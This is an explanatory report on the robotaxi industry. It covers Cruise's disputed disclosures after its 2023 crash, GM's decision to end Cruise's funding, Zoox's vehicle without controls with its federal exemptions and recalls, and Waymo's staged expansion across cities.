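Cruise and the DMV still disagree about what the DMV saw. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting told Quinn Emanuel that they had shown the full video, though with glitches, and some recalled officials looking away in shock. A forensic check of the director's computer could not settle the question. Cruise's chief legal officer, who was in the room with the head of the DMV, says he did not yet know about the dragging.

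Either way, nobody from Cruise described the dragging, so the dispute matters less than it seems. Colleagues later told investigators, mostly second-hand, that one attendee had been relieved the DMV had not noticed.

The CPUC's case also depends on conflicting memories of a phone call. The Cruise employee who called says he offered to show the video, but the analyst he spoke to swore that the employee made no such offer. Cruise's internal messages from before the dispute support the employee's account.

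The afternoon meeting with the city shows that the plan could work when the connection was working. Two of the four Cruise employees there had never seen the full video, and both noticed at once that the car moved again. One compared it to a "jolt of lightning".

Cruise's dealings with the press are harder to excuse, because no technical fault was involved. Its staff were still telling reporters that afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman, hours after the company's leaders had learned that this was false. The head of communications argued that Cruise owed the press nothing because it had informed its regulators. *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, quoting a city politician.

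Four days later the DMV asked for full footage. On 13 October Cruise showed it a different edit, without the camera angles that best captured the movement, and uploaded the original only after officials objected. At a meeting on 16 October DMV and highway patrol officials accused Cruise of misleading them. The suspension came eight days later, the same day GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors about Cruise's plans to expand.

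### Did Cruise mean to mislead regulators?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It mainly argued that Cruise was unlikely to have been trying to hide the dragging from the DMV, because it had sent the full video to NHTSA and shown it to the city on the same day.

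In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the crime of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps to set terms.

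The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Prosecutors accepted that technical problems had cut off the video at the NHTSA meeting and that Cruise sent the full video that afternoon. They charged the company only over the written report, which left out everything after the car first stopped, although NHTSA requires post-crash details.

The reason for the omission is disputed. Quinn Emanuel attributed it to weak supervision and a misreading of the rules. A paralegal who says he did not know about the dragging wrote the draft, and some employees thought they had to describe only the collision. But the two lawyers who received the draft for approval had both attended the NHTSA meeting that morning. One was the deputy general counsel, who had called the car's movement after the collision the biggest issue, and the other had noticed that the video cut out before it. The draft went through several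 small changes, such as from "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody added the dragging. In a second report about a week later, Cruise told NHTSA that there were no updates. It corrected the record on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

The two accounts could both be true. Quinn Emanuel said only that intent was unproven, and federal investigators could look further. The offence also covers an intent to "influence", which is broader than an intent to deceive. A company that knows the agency has the video can still leave a damaging fact out of a report to steer the investigation.

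However, Quinn Emanuel's innocent explanation of the written report is hard to maintain after Cruise's admission. The admission is imperfect evidence, because no court tested it and companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial. But Cruise made it against its own interest, while Quinn Emanuel was reporting to the companies that had hired it. Nobody has disproved the firm's conclusion about the meetings themselves. When Cruise announced the findings in January 2024, it described the conclusion about intent as applying to its oral briefings.

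The programmer Dan Luu thinks the behaviour Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies, and that most large ones would have been less open than Cruise. That may explain why Cruise's staff thought they were cooperating. It would not have reassured the DMV, which relied on information from Cruise to decide whether the cars were safe.

### The penalties and the halt

| Date | Consequence |
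|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA opens an investigation into how Cruise's cars behave around pedestrians |
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 27 October 2023 | Cruise tells NHTSA that it is pausing driverless cars in every city. It later stops supervised driving too |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 driving systems |
| 19–20 November 2023 | Chief executive Kyle Vogt and his co-founder Dan Kan resign |
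| December 2023 | Cruise dismisses nine executives, then lays off 24% of its staff, about 900 people |
| By May 2024 | Cruise settles with the injured woman for $8–12 million |
| June 2024 | The CPUC approves a penalty of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |

The nine people dismissed included the chief operating officer and the chief legal officer, according to Claims Journal (2024). The settlement figure comes from *In a single night* (Mathews, 2024).

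The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, an amount Cruise was losing roughly every seven hours in 2023. The suspension cost it far more, because it could no longer earn fares or log driverless miles in the city where it did most of its business.

Cruise's reporting problems went beyond this crash. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company reviewed its earlier crash reports and added details about the driving system's role in four of them. All four were low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and safety measures.

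Cruise put cars back on the road in Phoenix in spring 2024, first driven by hand and then with safety drivers supervising the system. It added Dallas and Houston. In August it agreed to offer rides through Uber from 2025, and in September it sent a few cars back to California, to Mountain View and Sunnyvale. By December it had still not reopened its service to the public.

### GM's decision and the accounts

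On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the considerable time and resources needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year by folding Cruise's engineers into its own work on driver assistance. Barra told analysts that running a taxi fleet was not GM's core business.

GM's annual reports list Cruise separately. The table shows Cruise's rounded adjusted operating losses, which leave out one-off items such as restructuring costs.

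| Year | Adjusted operating loss, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 0.6 |
| 2018 | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 1.0 |
| 2020 | 0.9 |
| 2021 | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 1.7 |

Cruise lost more in 2023 than Uber lost on its self-driving unit in five years. About $1.3 billion of the 2024 loss came in the first nine months, before GM withdrew. Cruise reported only about $100 million a year in revenue from 2019 to 2023. Revenue was already at that level before Cruise charged for its first ride, so very little of it can have come from fares.

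News reports often say that Cruise cost GM "more than $10 billion", but they use the figure for different things. Mathews used it in May 2024 for the money GM had put into the company, while others used it for Cruise's total operating losses by the time GM withdrew. According to the annual reports, those losses passed $10 billion in mid-2024 and reached about $10.9 billion by the end of that year.

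GM's own investment in Cruise was similar in size to Cruise's losses, but the two figures differ in what they include. Outside investors such as Honda, Microsoft and SoftBank paid for part of the losses. GM also spent money that did not fund Cruise's engineering, including $2.1 billion to buy SoftBank's shares in 2022.

### Why GM stopped

People have attributed GM's withdrawal to Cruise's cost, its loss of public trust, Waymo's lead, and technology that still needed frequent help from remote staff.

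Cruise had no service in 2024 because it had lost trust, but that does not fully explain why GM gave up in December, more than a year after the suspension. By then GM had replaced Cruise's leaders, most of the investigations had ended in modest penalties, and cars were back on the road with safety drivers. Arizona and Texas had never suspended Cruise, which had chosen to stop service there. GM could have reopened in those states first if it had thought the business was worth the money.

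Cost is a stronger explanation, and it is close to the one GM gave. Cruise's losses were already growing before the crash, from $1.36 billion in the first nine months of 2022 to $1.9 billion in the same months of 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Other carmakers gave up without a scandal, as Ford and Volkswagen did when they closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they jointly backed, in October 2022. But GM had accepted large losses for eight years because it expected Cruise to earn tens of billions of dollars later, so it must have become less confident of that income or less willing to wait for it.

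Waymo's lead helps explain why GM stopped funding Cruise. When the DMV suspended Cruise, the two companies were competing in San Francisco under similar permits. A year later, Waymo was providing about 150,000 paid rides a week across its cities, while Cruise was providing none. GM would have had to pay to return Cruise to service and then to expand it for years against an established competitor, with no assurance of winning enough riders. Waymo's lead was partly a result of the crash, so lost trust and competition were connected causes.

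The evidence on remote help is more ambiguous. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that workers intervened to assist Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that the company had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle. Vogt replied on Hacker News that the mileage figure counted how often a car opened a session with a remote assistant, and that many cars solved the problem before the assistant had looked at it, because the software asked for help early. Cruise told CNBC that its cars opened a session every four to five miles (reposted by Newsio, 2023). Gizmodo quoted Vogt's estimate that the cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time.

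If each car needed remote help 4% of the time, one assistant could in theory serve 25 cars. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about four people, so Cruise would have needed roughly one assistant for every six cars, about a ninth of the workforce the *Times* described. The real share was probably higher, because calls bunch together and assistants must be free to answer quickly. Even so, most of the staff must have been doing other jobs, such as cleaning, charging or retrieving cars, so remote help was probably not what made Cruise unaffordable.

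A robotaxi that needs remote help may still succeed. Every large driverless service uses remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on an investigation begun in February 2026 and confirms that the industry still depends on remote workers.

The stronger argument is that Cruise's software was not ready for the number of cars it was running. Former employees told Mathews that cars froze at four-way stops and struggled to detect objects low on the ground, and one said "these vehicles were not ready". Another said that Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch and had reduced the fleet or stopped it when small problems appeared. One person who worked there said that in 2023 Cruise set a target of $150 million in annual revenue and Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly". The crash fits this argument, since the car failed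 partly because it did not detect a person lying close to its bumper. Fixing such problems would have taken more time and money, which GM no longer wanted to spend.

GM most likely withdrew because it thought the remaining cost was too high for the income it could expect. The crash and Cruise's handling of it brought that decision forward, because Cruise lost a year while Waymo kept growing. Before the crash, Cruise had almost no revenue and its losses were rising by about 40% a year, so GM might have faced the same decision later anyway.

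GM bears some responsibility for how Cruise was run. It mostly left the company to manage itself, but Mathews reported that GM executives held four of the seven seats on Cruise's board, with Barra as chair. Cruise expanded rapidly in 2023 under that board.

### What GM did with Cruise

GM bought out Cruise's other shareholders and in February 2025 laid off about half of its remaining staff, roughly 1,000 people. The rest moved to GM's work on personal cars. A few months later GM hired Sterling Anderson as its chief product officer. Anderson had co-founded Aurora, the company that took over Uber's self-driving unit.

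GM already sold Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In December 2024 it was available on more than 20 vehicle models, and customers were driving over 10 million miles a month with it. In October 2025 GM announced an "eyes-off" system for 2028 that would let drivers look away on highways. GM said it was building the system partly with Cruise's simulation tools and with driving models trained on five million driverless miles.

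GM extended the plan on 21 October 2026. The system will still appear first on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, then on petrol-powered full-size SUVs and light pickups, and later on crossovers, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026). GM has begun track tests but has set no dates for models after the Escalade, according to EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* (2026).

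Personal cars suit GM's finances better than robotaxis do. Customers buy the vehicles, so GM does not have to own, clean or charge a fleet, and it can sell the software to people who already buy its trucks. In *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs*, Compton (2026) describes AI and software as a possible source of growing revenue.

GM's eyes-off system can also hand control back to the driver, a fallback that Cruise's cars lacked. This makes it a Level 3 system, and drivers' inattention is a problem for it, as it was for Google before the company gave up on human backup. GM is limiting the risk by starting on highways, where there are few pedestrians and no ordinary intersections.

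Chilton (2026) reports in *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You* that GM still hopes customers' cars will eventually run errands with nobody aboard. Those cars would need a Level 4 system, and GM would again have to show that its software could respond safely after a collision when nobody is inside to check.

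## Zoox and the car without a steering wheel

Uber, Cruise and Waymo all fitted their driving systems to cars that were already on sale. Zoox, founded in 2014, set out to design the car as well, because a taxi that drives itself doesn't need a driver's seat or a steering wheel. That choice meant years of work before Zoox could earn anything, and it led to a three-year dispute with NHTSA over whether the vehicle was legal. Zoox charged its first fares in August 2026.

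### What the design gains and costs

Zoox unveiled the vehicle in December 2020. It is a boxy electric car about 12 feet long that seats four passengers in two facing pairs. The two ends are alike and all four wheels steer, so the car can leave a dead end without turning around. Zoox (2022) told NHTSA that the car had more than 100 new safety features, including a horseshoe-shaped airbag, sliding doors, and cameras, radar and lidar with overlapping views all around the car.

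The gain in space is smaller than it sounds, because one of Waymo's Jaguars also carries four passengers and loses only the driver's seat. But Zoox fits four into a car about three and a half feet shorter, and nobody has to sit in the middle of the back seat.

Redundancy is a stronger argument for the design. A Level 4 car has to handle its own failures, so it needs backup steering, brakes and power. Zoox could plan these from the start, whereas its rivals have to add them to cars whose designers expected a person to step in.

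Zoox also avoids paying for a steering wheel, pedals and dashboard that nobody will use, and for converting the car afterward. But it bears the whole cost of developing a vehicle, so it saves money only if it builds a great many. If design, tooling and crash tests cost $1 billion, for example, they would add $10,000 to the cost of each car if Zoox built 100,000, but $200,000 if it built 5,000.

Zoox designed its own vehicle, so it could not rely on a carmaker's crash tests and assembly line, as a company that buys Jaguars can. It began testing prototypes in 2018 and spent 18 months after the unveiling on tests for federal certification. In 2025 it opened a factory in Hayward, California, designed to build up to 10,000 vehicles a year.

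A car without a steering wheel has no place for a safety driver, so Zoox tests its software in Toyota Highlanders fitted with its equipment, with a person at the wheel. Cruise and Waymo could offer supervised rides in their cars before they removed the driver, but Zoox cannot do this in its own vehicle. If the vehicle gets stuck, police officers and firefighters cannot drive it away, so Zoox has to send staff who can take control of it.

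### The founder's removal and the sale to Amazon

Tim Kentley-Klay, an Australian designer, founded Zoox with Jesse Levinson, an engineer who had worked on Stanford's driverless cars. In July 2018 the company raised $500 million at a valuation of $3.2 billion. A few weeks later the board dismissed Kentley-Klay, who was chief executive. He wrote on Twitter that it had given him no warning, no reason and no chance to reply, and he accused the directors of choosing a little money in hand over real progress. The board never publicly explained the decision. Levinson stayed as president, and Aicha Evans, a senior executive at Intel, took over as chief executive in early 2019.

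Whatever the directors objected to, the vehicle that Zoox unveiled two years later was still the two-way car without driving controls that Kentley-Klay had argued for.

The idea was expensive, and Zoox had no parent company to pay for it, unlike Cruise, which had GM, and Waymo, which had Alphabet. It had no revenue and had to return to investors every year or so. The pandemic hit in 2020, just as Zoox needed more money. The company cut contract staff who supervised its test cars, and in May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was considering a sale. Amazon agreed to buy it in June. The price was $1.3 billion, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Probes Zoox Self-Certification Process*, or about 40% of Zoox's 2018 valuation.

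Under Amazon, Zoox grew from around 900 employees to more than 1,800 by late 2022. Amazon does not publish Zoox's losses, which are small compared with its other spending. Amazon has therefore not had to defend Zoox's costs to shareholders, as GM did each quarter for Cruise.

### Safety standards written for drivers

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA publishes, and do not need approval before they sell a new model. The agency can check compliance afterwards. Selling a vehicle that does not comply, or putting one into commercial use, is illegal unless NHTSA grants an exemption.

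Most of the standards cover things a robotaxi also needs, such as strong seat belts, but others are written for cars with a human driver. Zoox eventually sought exemptions from parts of eight standards. The table lists them, with an example of a rule that causes difficulty in each.

| Standard | Subject | A rule written for a driver |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | Defrosting | A windscreen the driver can see through |
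| 104 | Wiping and washing | Windscreen wipers |
| 108 | Lamps | An indicator that cancels as the steering wheel turns back |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Mirrors |
| 135 | Brakes | A brake pedal |
| 201 | Interior impact | Sun visors |
| 205 | Glass | Windows clear enough to drive by |
| 208 | Crash protection | Airbag warning labels on the visors |

No federal standard tests how well an ADS drives, so a company can put its software in an ordinary Jaguar, with wipers and pedals intact, and run it without a driver or federal permission. Waymo's purpose-built van keeps its steering wheel and pedals for this reason. Zoox came under closer federal review than its rivals because its car lacked such parts.

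### Zoox certifies its own car

On 30 June 2022 Zoox certified that its vehicle met every applicable standard. It argued that the law requires standards to set a level of performance rather than dictate a design, so a rule about a control should apply according to its purpose. Zoox could test compliance with 20 of the standards exactly as NHTSA prescribes. Four others needed small changes to the test, and for another three Zoox wrote its own method of applying the controls.

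Zoox cited cases in which NHTSA had been flexible. In 1999 the agency accepted a hybrid car whose engine restarted by itself, although a 1968 rule, read literally, forbade this. In 2016 it decided that a rule requiring the brake "to be depressed" allowed the car to apply the brake itself. These precedents are weaker than Zoox needed because both cars still had a driver and a full set of controls. NHTSA had reinterpreted how a control could work, which is a smaller change than allowing a car without that control.

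NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain the reasoning behind its certification in September 2022. After reading the reply, the agency opened a formal inquiry in March 2023. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), it wanted to know how far the certification relied on test methods that Zoox had written and on the company's own decisions that some standards did not apply.

Inspectors examined two vehicles, and in December 2024 NHTSA sent Zoox a report listing several apparent violations. Understanding AI's *Amazon's self-driving unit just hit a major setback*, published the following March, treated the report as a serious threat to Zoox because its custom vehicle lacked features the rules seemed to require. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the car itself when it could have asked for an exemption.

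GM, by contrast, asked for permission. In February 2022 it petitioned NHTSA to exempt the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel that it was developing for Cruise. The agency had still not decided in July 2024, when GM dropped the vehicle and blamed regulatory uncertainty. Zoox's car had been carrying employees on public roads in Foster City, where Zoox is based, since early 2023, and NHTSA never ordered it off the road while the inquiry continued. Certifying the car was legally risky, but it gave Zoox more than two years of driving that a petition might not have allowed.

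Tesla has since taken the same route with the Cybercab, and NHTSA is questioning that certification too.

### The 2025 exemption for free rides

NHTSA has a separate power to exempt vehicles for research and demonstrations. Until 2025 it used this power for imported vehicles, including 347 driverless ones between 2016 and 2024. In April 2025 it opened the programme to American-built vehicles, and Zoox applied on 5 June. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company made no legal concessions, maintaining that it had certified the car in good faith and was applying to settle the matter.

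NHTSA (2025) granted the exemption on 4 August for one year, and closed its inquiry the same day. Zoox had to remove or cover every label claiming that the cars met federal standards. The main operating conditions were:

- no fares, subscriptions or other charges for transport
- at most 50 vehicles at once until Zoox had reported on a full month's driving
- only roads with posted limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph around Las Vegas
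- no driving in heavy rain or fog, or in wind above 25 mph
- a trained remote assistant always on duty and ready to make any car stop or pull over

Zoox also had to report any crash to NHTSA within one business day. It had five business days to report any car that blocked a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not move without help. Cruise cars that stalled this way had turned San Francisco's fire department against the company.

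Zoox had argued in its application that the law did not forbid commercial activity under such an exemption. NHTSA banned fares anyway, so rides were free when Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas that September.

### The 2026 exemption for paid rides

To charge passengers, Zoox needed a different kind of exemption, which it applied for on 22 August 2025. The law offers several grounds, and Zoox chose the one that lets a vehicle break particular standards if obeying them would prevent the company from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that complies. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) opened the request to public comment in March 2026 and drew 120 comments.

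NHTSA announced its approval on 30 July. The exemption took effect on 31 July 2026, four days before the old one ran out, and lasts until 31 July 2028. NHTSA (2026) accepted Zoox's safety argument but kept control over how the service grows. It will issue Operational Authorizations, which it can widen as the software improves.

That caution makes sense, because there was little driving data for judging overall safety. Even if 100 robotaxis each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover under four million miles a year, far too few to measure its risk of fatal crashes. NHTSA must have relied mostly on the vehicle's design, tests and Zoox's procedures.

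The exemption lets Zoox put up to 2,500 vehicles a year into service, or 5,000 over the two years, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. The yearly cap is set by law. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised it to as many as 100,000, but the Senate never passed it. At 2,500 a year, the Hayward factory would run at a quarter of its planned capacity.

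The agency also had to change a rule so that vehicles built before an exemption could qualify for it. Without that change, Zoox might have had to keep the rides in its existing robotaxis free or stop offering them.

Exemptions may not be necessary for long. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists proposals to rewrite the standards for brakes, wipers and defrosting, and plans to do the same for mirrors, lamps and sun visors. NHTSA is also helping to fund a three-year, $5 million project to develop the first federal standards for how well an automated driving system drives. If both efforts succeed, federal standards would cover a robotaxi's driving ability and no longer require it to have equipment such as wipers.

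### The service in late 2026

Zoox needed state as well as federal approval, because states license taxi services. Smart Cities Dive reported in the summer that Zoox was working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides. On 5 August, Zoox announced that fares would begin the following week in Las Vegas, ahead of California, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026) reported that Zoox was the first American company to charge for rides in a driverless car without human controls. A trip could cost more than an Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

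| City | Stage |
|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Public rides since September 2025, paid since August 2026, airport trips since September 2026 |
| San Francisco | Open to early riders, and extended to much of the city in December 2026 |
| Austin and Miami | Testing |
| Atlanta | On the streets since November 2026, no public rides yet |
| Santa Monica | Employee rides since November 2026, public waiting list to follow |

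The airport trips run between Harry Reid International and the Strip, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). In mid-November, Herger's *Zoox Begins Tests in Atlanta* (2026) described only the Las Vegas service as commercial. Zoox had concentrated on downtown in San Francisco, but on 7 December Maxwell's *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (2026) reported that it was adding eight neighbourhoods, including the Sunset, the Richmond and Bayview, and extending its hours. To charge fares there, Zoox would need both of California's deployment permits.

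Atlanta and Santa Monica are at an earlier stage. CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* (2026) places the first cars in a few areas of northwest Atlanta. According to Hall's *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (2026), Zoox is carrying its own staff in Santa Monica before it opens a waiting list.

The best public evidence of the fleet's size is a July 2026 recall of all 105 driverless robotaxis that Zoox had run on public roads since late April. Waymo has about 4,000. At the start of 2026, Zoox said it had carried around 300,000 riders since it began. Waymo now provides more paid rides than that in a week.

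### Five recalls

Zoox has filed at least five software recalls with NHTSA since the start of 2025. All but the most recent covered its Highlander test cars, which made up at least three quarters of the vehicles running its software in spring 2025.

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 258 | Sudden hard braking |
| 1 May 2025 | 270 | Wrong prediction of another vehicle's movement |
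| 22 May 2025 | 270 | Moving off after losing track of a person lying beside the car |
| December 2025 | 332 | Crossing lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections |
| July 2026 | 105 | Possible failure to detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes |

The braking recall followed an investigation that NHTSA opened in May 2024, after crash reports showed other vehicles running into the back of Zoox's test cars. Zoox told the agency that the two faults behind the braking had not recurred after 28 April 2024 and had never occurred in its robotaxis. Zoox considered the faults too mild and rare to be a safety defect. NHTSA disagreed, and in March 2025 Zoox filed a recall for software it had already replaced.

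The recall of 1 May followed a crash three weeks earlier in Las Vegas, when an empty robotaxi collided with a car approaching from the side. The software predicted that the other car would keep moving, but the car stopped, and the robotaxi braked too late. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers software releases from before 17 April, so Zoox had a correction nine days after the crash.

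NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes potentially the most serious fault. A robotaxi that was stopped or moving at less than about 1 mph could lose track of someone lying right beside it and drive on. Zoox discovered this in May 2025, when a person on an electric scooter hit one of its cars in San Francisco and fell next to it. The car started moving again but did not touch the rider.

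This was close to the failure that had ended Cruise's service 19 months earlier, which was publicly known by then. Zoox did have a safeguard that Cruise lacked or had not made effective, a system separate from the software that tracks people, which detects impacts and alerts remote staff. That system can't help if someone falls beside the car without touching it.

The two later recalls concern more ordinary driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* describes cars that strayed over lane lines near intersections for up to nine months. Zoox had updated them all by 19 December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the smoke fault could send a car into an emergency scene with reduced visibility.

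Zoox's five recalls show that in 2025 its software was still making mistakes in basic tasks such as staying in lane and predicting whether a car would stop. They aren't evidence that its cars are more dangerous than others, since a software recall costs little and companies differ in how readily they file one.

### Why Zoox is behind

Zoox presents its slow pace as the result of doing the job properly. It told NHTSA that safety was "foundational" and that designing the vehicle, the driving system and the service together let it control all three. Its critics think the custom vehicle was an unnecessary burden that brought legal trouble its rivals avoided.

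Zoox is behind Waymo largely because it started later. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened driverless rides to the public in 2020. Zoox also took eleven years, from 2014 to 2025. Cruise, founded in 2013, took only eight, but its software was not ready. Zoox should still have been quicker than Google, since it could hire experienced engineers and buy better sensors and computers than Google had at the same stage, so something else must have slowed it down.

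The rules are partly responsible. They kept Zoox from charging fares during its first eleven months of public service. While the 2025 exemption was in force, Zoox also needed separate permission for each vehicle that NHTSA had not already listed, which probably slowed the fleet's growth.

Federal law never prevented Zoox from running a taxi service in its Highlanders, which have pedals, mirrors and wipers. By late 2022 it had a California permit to run them with nobody at the wheel in part of Foster City. Zoox used them only for testing and waited to carry the public until it could use its own vehicle. The design delayed Zoox mainly because the company chose to tie its service to a car that was hard to build and license.

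Zoox publishes so little that it is difficult to tell whether it moved slowly out of caution or because it wasn't ready. It looked careful when it carried employees for years before the public, but not when it certified the car without asking regulators first or resisted the braking recall. The 2025 recalls suggest that software that needed more work held Zoox back at least as much as caution did.

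The new exemption lets Zoox add up to 2,500 vehicles a year, which will help to distinguish between these explanations. Its fleet grew from at most 64 robotaxis in August 2025 to 105 in July 2026, or by about four a month. At that pace, Zoox will use less than 2% of its first year's allowance, and the federal rules will no longer plausibly explain the fleet's size.

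## How Waymo went from test rides to a service in more than a dozen cities

Waymo took almost twelve years to open a driverless service to the public in one area, and nearly five more to reach its fifth metropolitan area. It then entered ten more between January and September 2026.

### The stages

At each stage Waymo lifted one or two limits and kept the rest.

| Date | Step | Limit lifted | Limits that stayed |
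|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Google tests cars on California roads | None | Safety driver, no public riders |
| October 2015 | Steve Mahan rides alone in Austin | Safety driver, for a demonstration | Chosen route, 25 mph, no public service |
| October 2017 | Driverless tests in Chandler, near Phoenix | Safety driver, on test runs | Part of one suburb, Waymo staff only |
| December 2018 | Waymo One, a paid service near Phoenix | Free rides only | Safety driver, a few hundred invited customers |
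| October 2020 | Driverless rides for anyone near Phoenix | Safety driver and invitations | About 50 square miles of suburbs |
| November 2022 | Rides to Phoenix airport | No airports | No freeways |
| June 2024 | San Francisco opens to everyone | Waiting list | No freeways or airport there |
| November 2025 | Freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area | City streets only | Selected riders |
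| 2026 | Ten more metropolitan areas | Five areas only | No freeways anywhere since November |

Mahan rode in a small prototype that Google had designed itself, with no steering wheel or pedals. In 2017 Waymo retired it and put its system into Chrysler minivans, which could drive at normal road speeds, already met federal standards, and let a safety driver take the wheel. Waymo gave up the idea of a car without controls at about the time Zoox was building its first prototypes of one.

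Waymo's paid service of 2018 had a person at the wheel, although the company had already run minivans without one. Those earlier tests covered streets that Waymo had picked, with an employee riding along. A paid service has to cope with every route in the area, because customers choose where they go. Waymo began giving some invited riders driverless trips in 2019, stopped the service when the pandemic began, and reopened it to everyone on 8 October 2020. In *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020), Waymo stressed that no human was driving these cars, either from inside or remotely.

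### The slow years

After the 2020 opening, Waymo stayed in the same Phoenix suburbs for more than a year and a half. The suburbs had been a good place to start because their streets were wide and dry, with few pedestrians. But most households there own cars, which made it hard to build a large taxi business, and success there was little evidence of how well the system would handle San Francisco.

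Waymo repeated the stages in San Francisco with a newer system in Jaguar cars. It began carrying invited members of the public with safety drivers in August 2021, and its own staff without safety drivers in March 2022. That November, it began offering free driverless rides to the public. The CPUC let Waymo charge for them in August 2023, in the same vote that approved Cruise's expansion. Waymo dropped its waiting list in June 2024, opening the service to everyone almost three years after the first invited riders.

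In early 2023 Waymo also cut 209 jobs, about 8% of its staff, as Google was laying off around 12,000 people. In July it ended its truck programme. Waymo had tested heavy trucks in several southern states, opened a hub in Dallas and signed up Daimler as a partner, but its 48 trucks still had safety drivers. It moved most of the truck engineers to ride-hailing, whereas Aurora had chosen to put trucks first.

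Waymo could withstand these setbacks because Alphabet kept funding it. Ending the truck work a few months before Cruise left the market also let Waymo put its engineers on its only service with paying riders.

### What a service needs that a demonstration does not

To carry passengers between any two points in an area, Waymo needed detailed maps and a way to test its software in far more situations than its cars could encounter on the road.

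Before Waymo opens an area, its staff drive the streets with the sensors running and build a three-dimensional map of lane edges, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The car compares live sensor data with this map to work out exactly where it is, so the software can focus on whatever has moved. Staff have to repeat the work in each new city, and the map goes out of date when a road crew shifts a lane.

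Simulation lets Waymo test its software in many more situations than its cars encounter on the road. By 2017 it was running 25,000 virtual cars through models of Austin, Phoenix and Mountain View, its home town, covering about eight million miles a day. Its real cars had taken more than six years to drive their first million. Engineers can simulate thousands of variations of one real encounter, such as a car cutting in, by changing the speed and timing. They can also replay a moment when a safety driver took over, to find out whether the car would have crashed without the takeover.

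Each city also needs depots where staff charge, clean and repair the cars, and neighbours sometimes object to them. In 2025, Santa Monica banned Waymo from charging cars overnight at two sites because residents complained about noise and light, and the two sides have been in court since.

Waymo also needs people to respond to requests for help from its cars. In early 2026, it told Senator Markey's investigation that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time, half of them in the Philippines. With roughly 3,000 cars then in service, that was about one assistant for every 43 cars.

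*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops in California in which remote staff helped a Waymo car between July and September 2026, or one every 206 miles. In 2023, Cruise's cars opened a session with a remote assistant every four or five miles. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since a Cruise car could open a session without stopping, but a difference of about forty times is too large for definitions alone to explain.

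### How Waymo decides that a city is ready

Waymo published its basic safety rule when it opened to the public. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) allows the company to enter a new area, use new software or remove a safety driver only after establishing that the step creates no unreasonable risk. "Absence of unreasonable risk" is the car industry's standard definition of safety, but it does not specify how much risk is reasonable or how to measure it.

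Waymo has since explained much of its method for judging readiness. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out the company's safety case for that method. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before each deployment.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
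| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement passes its test |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of an alert, sober driver |
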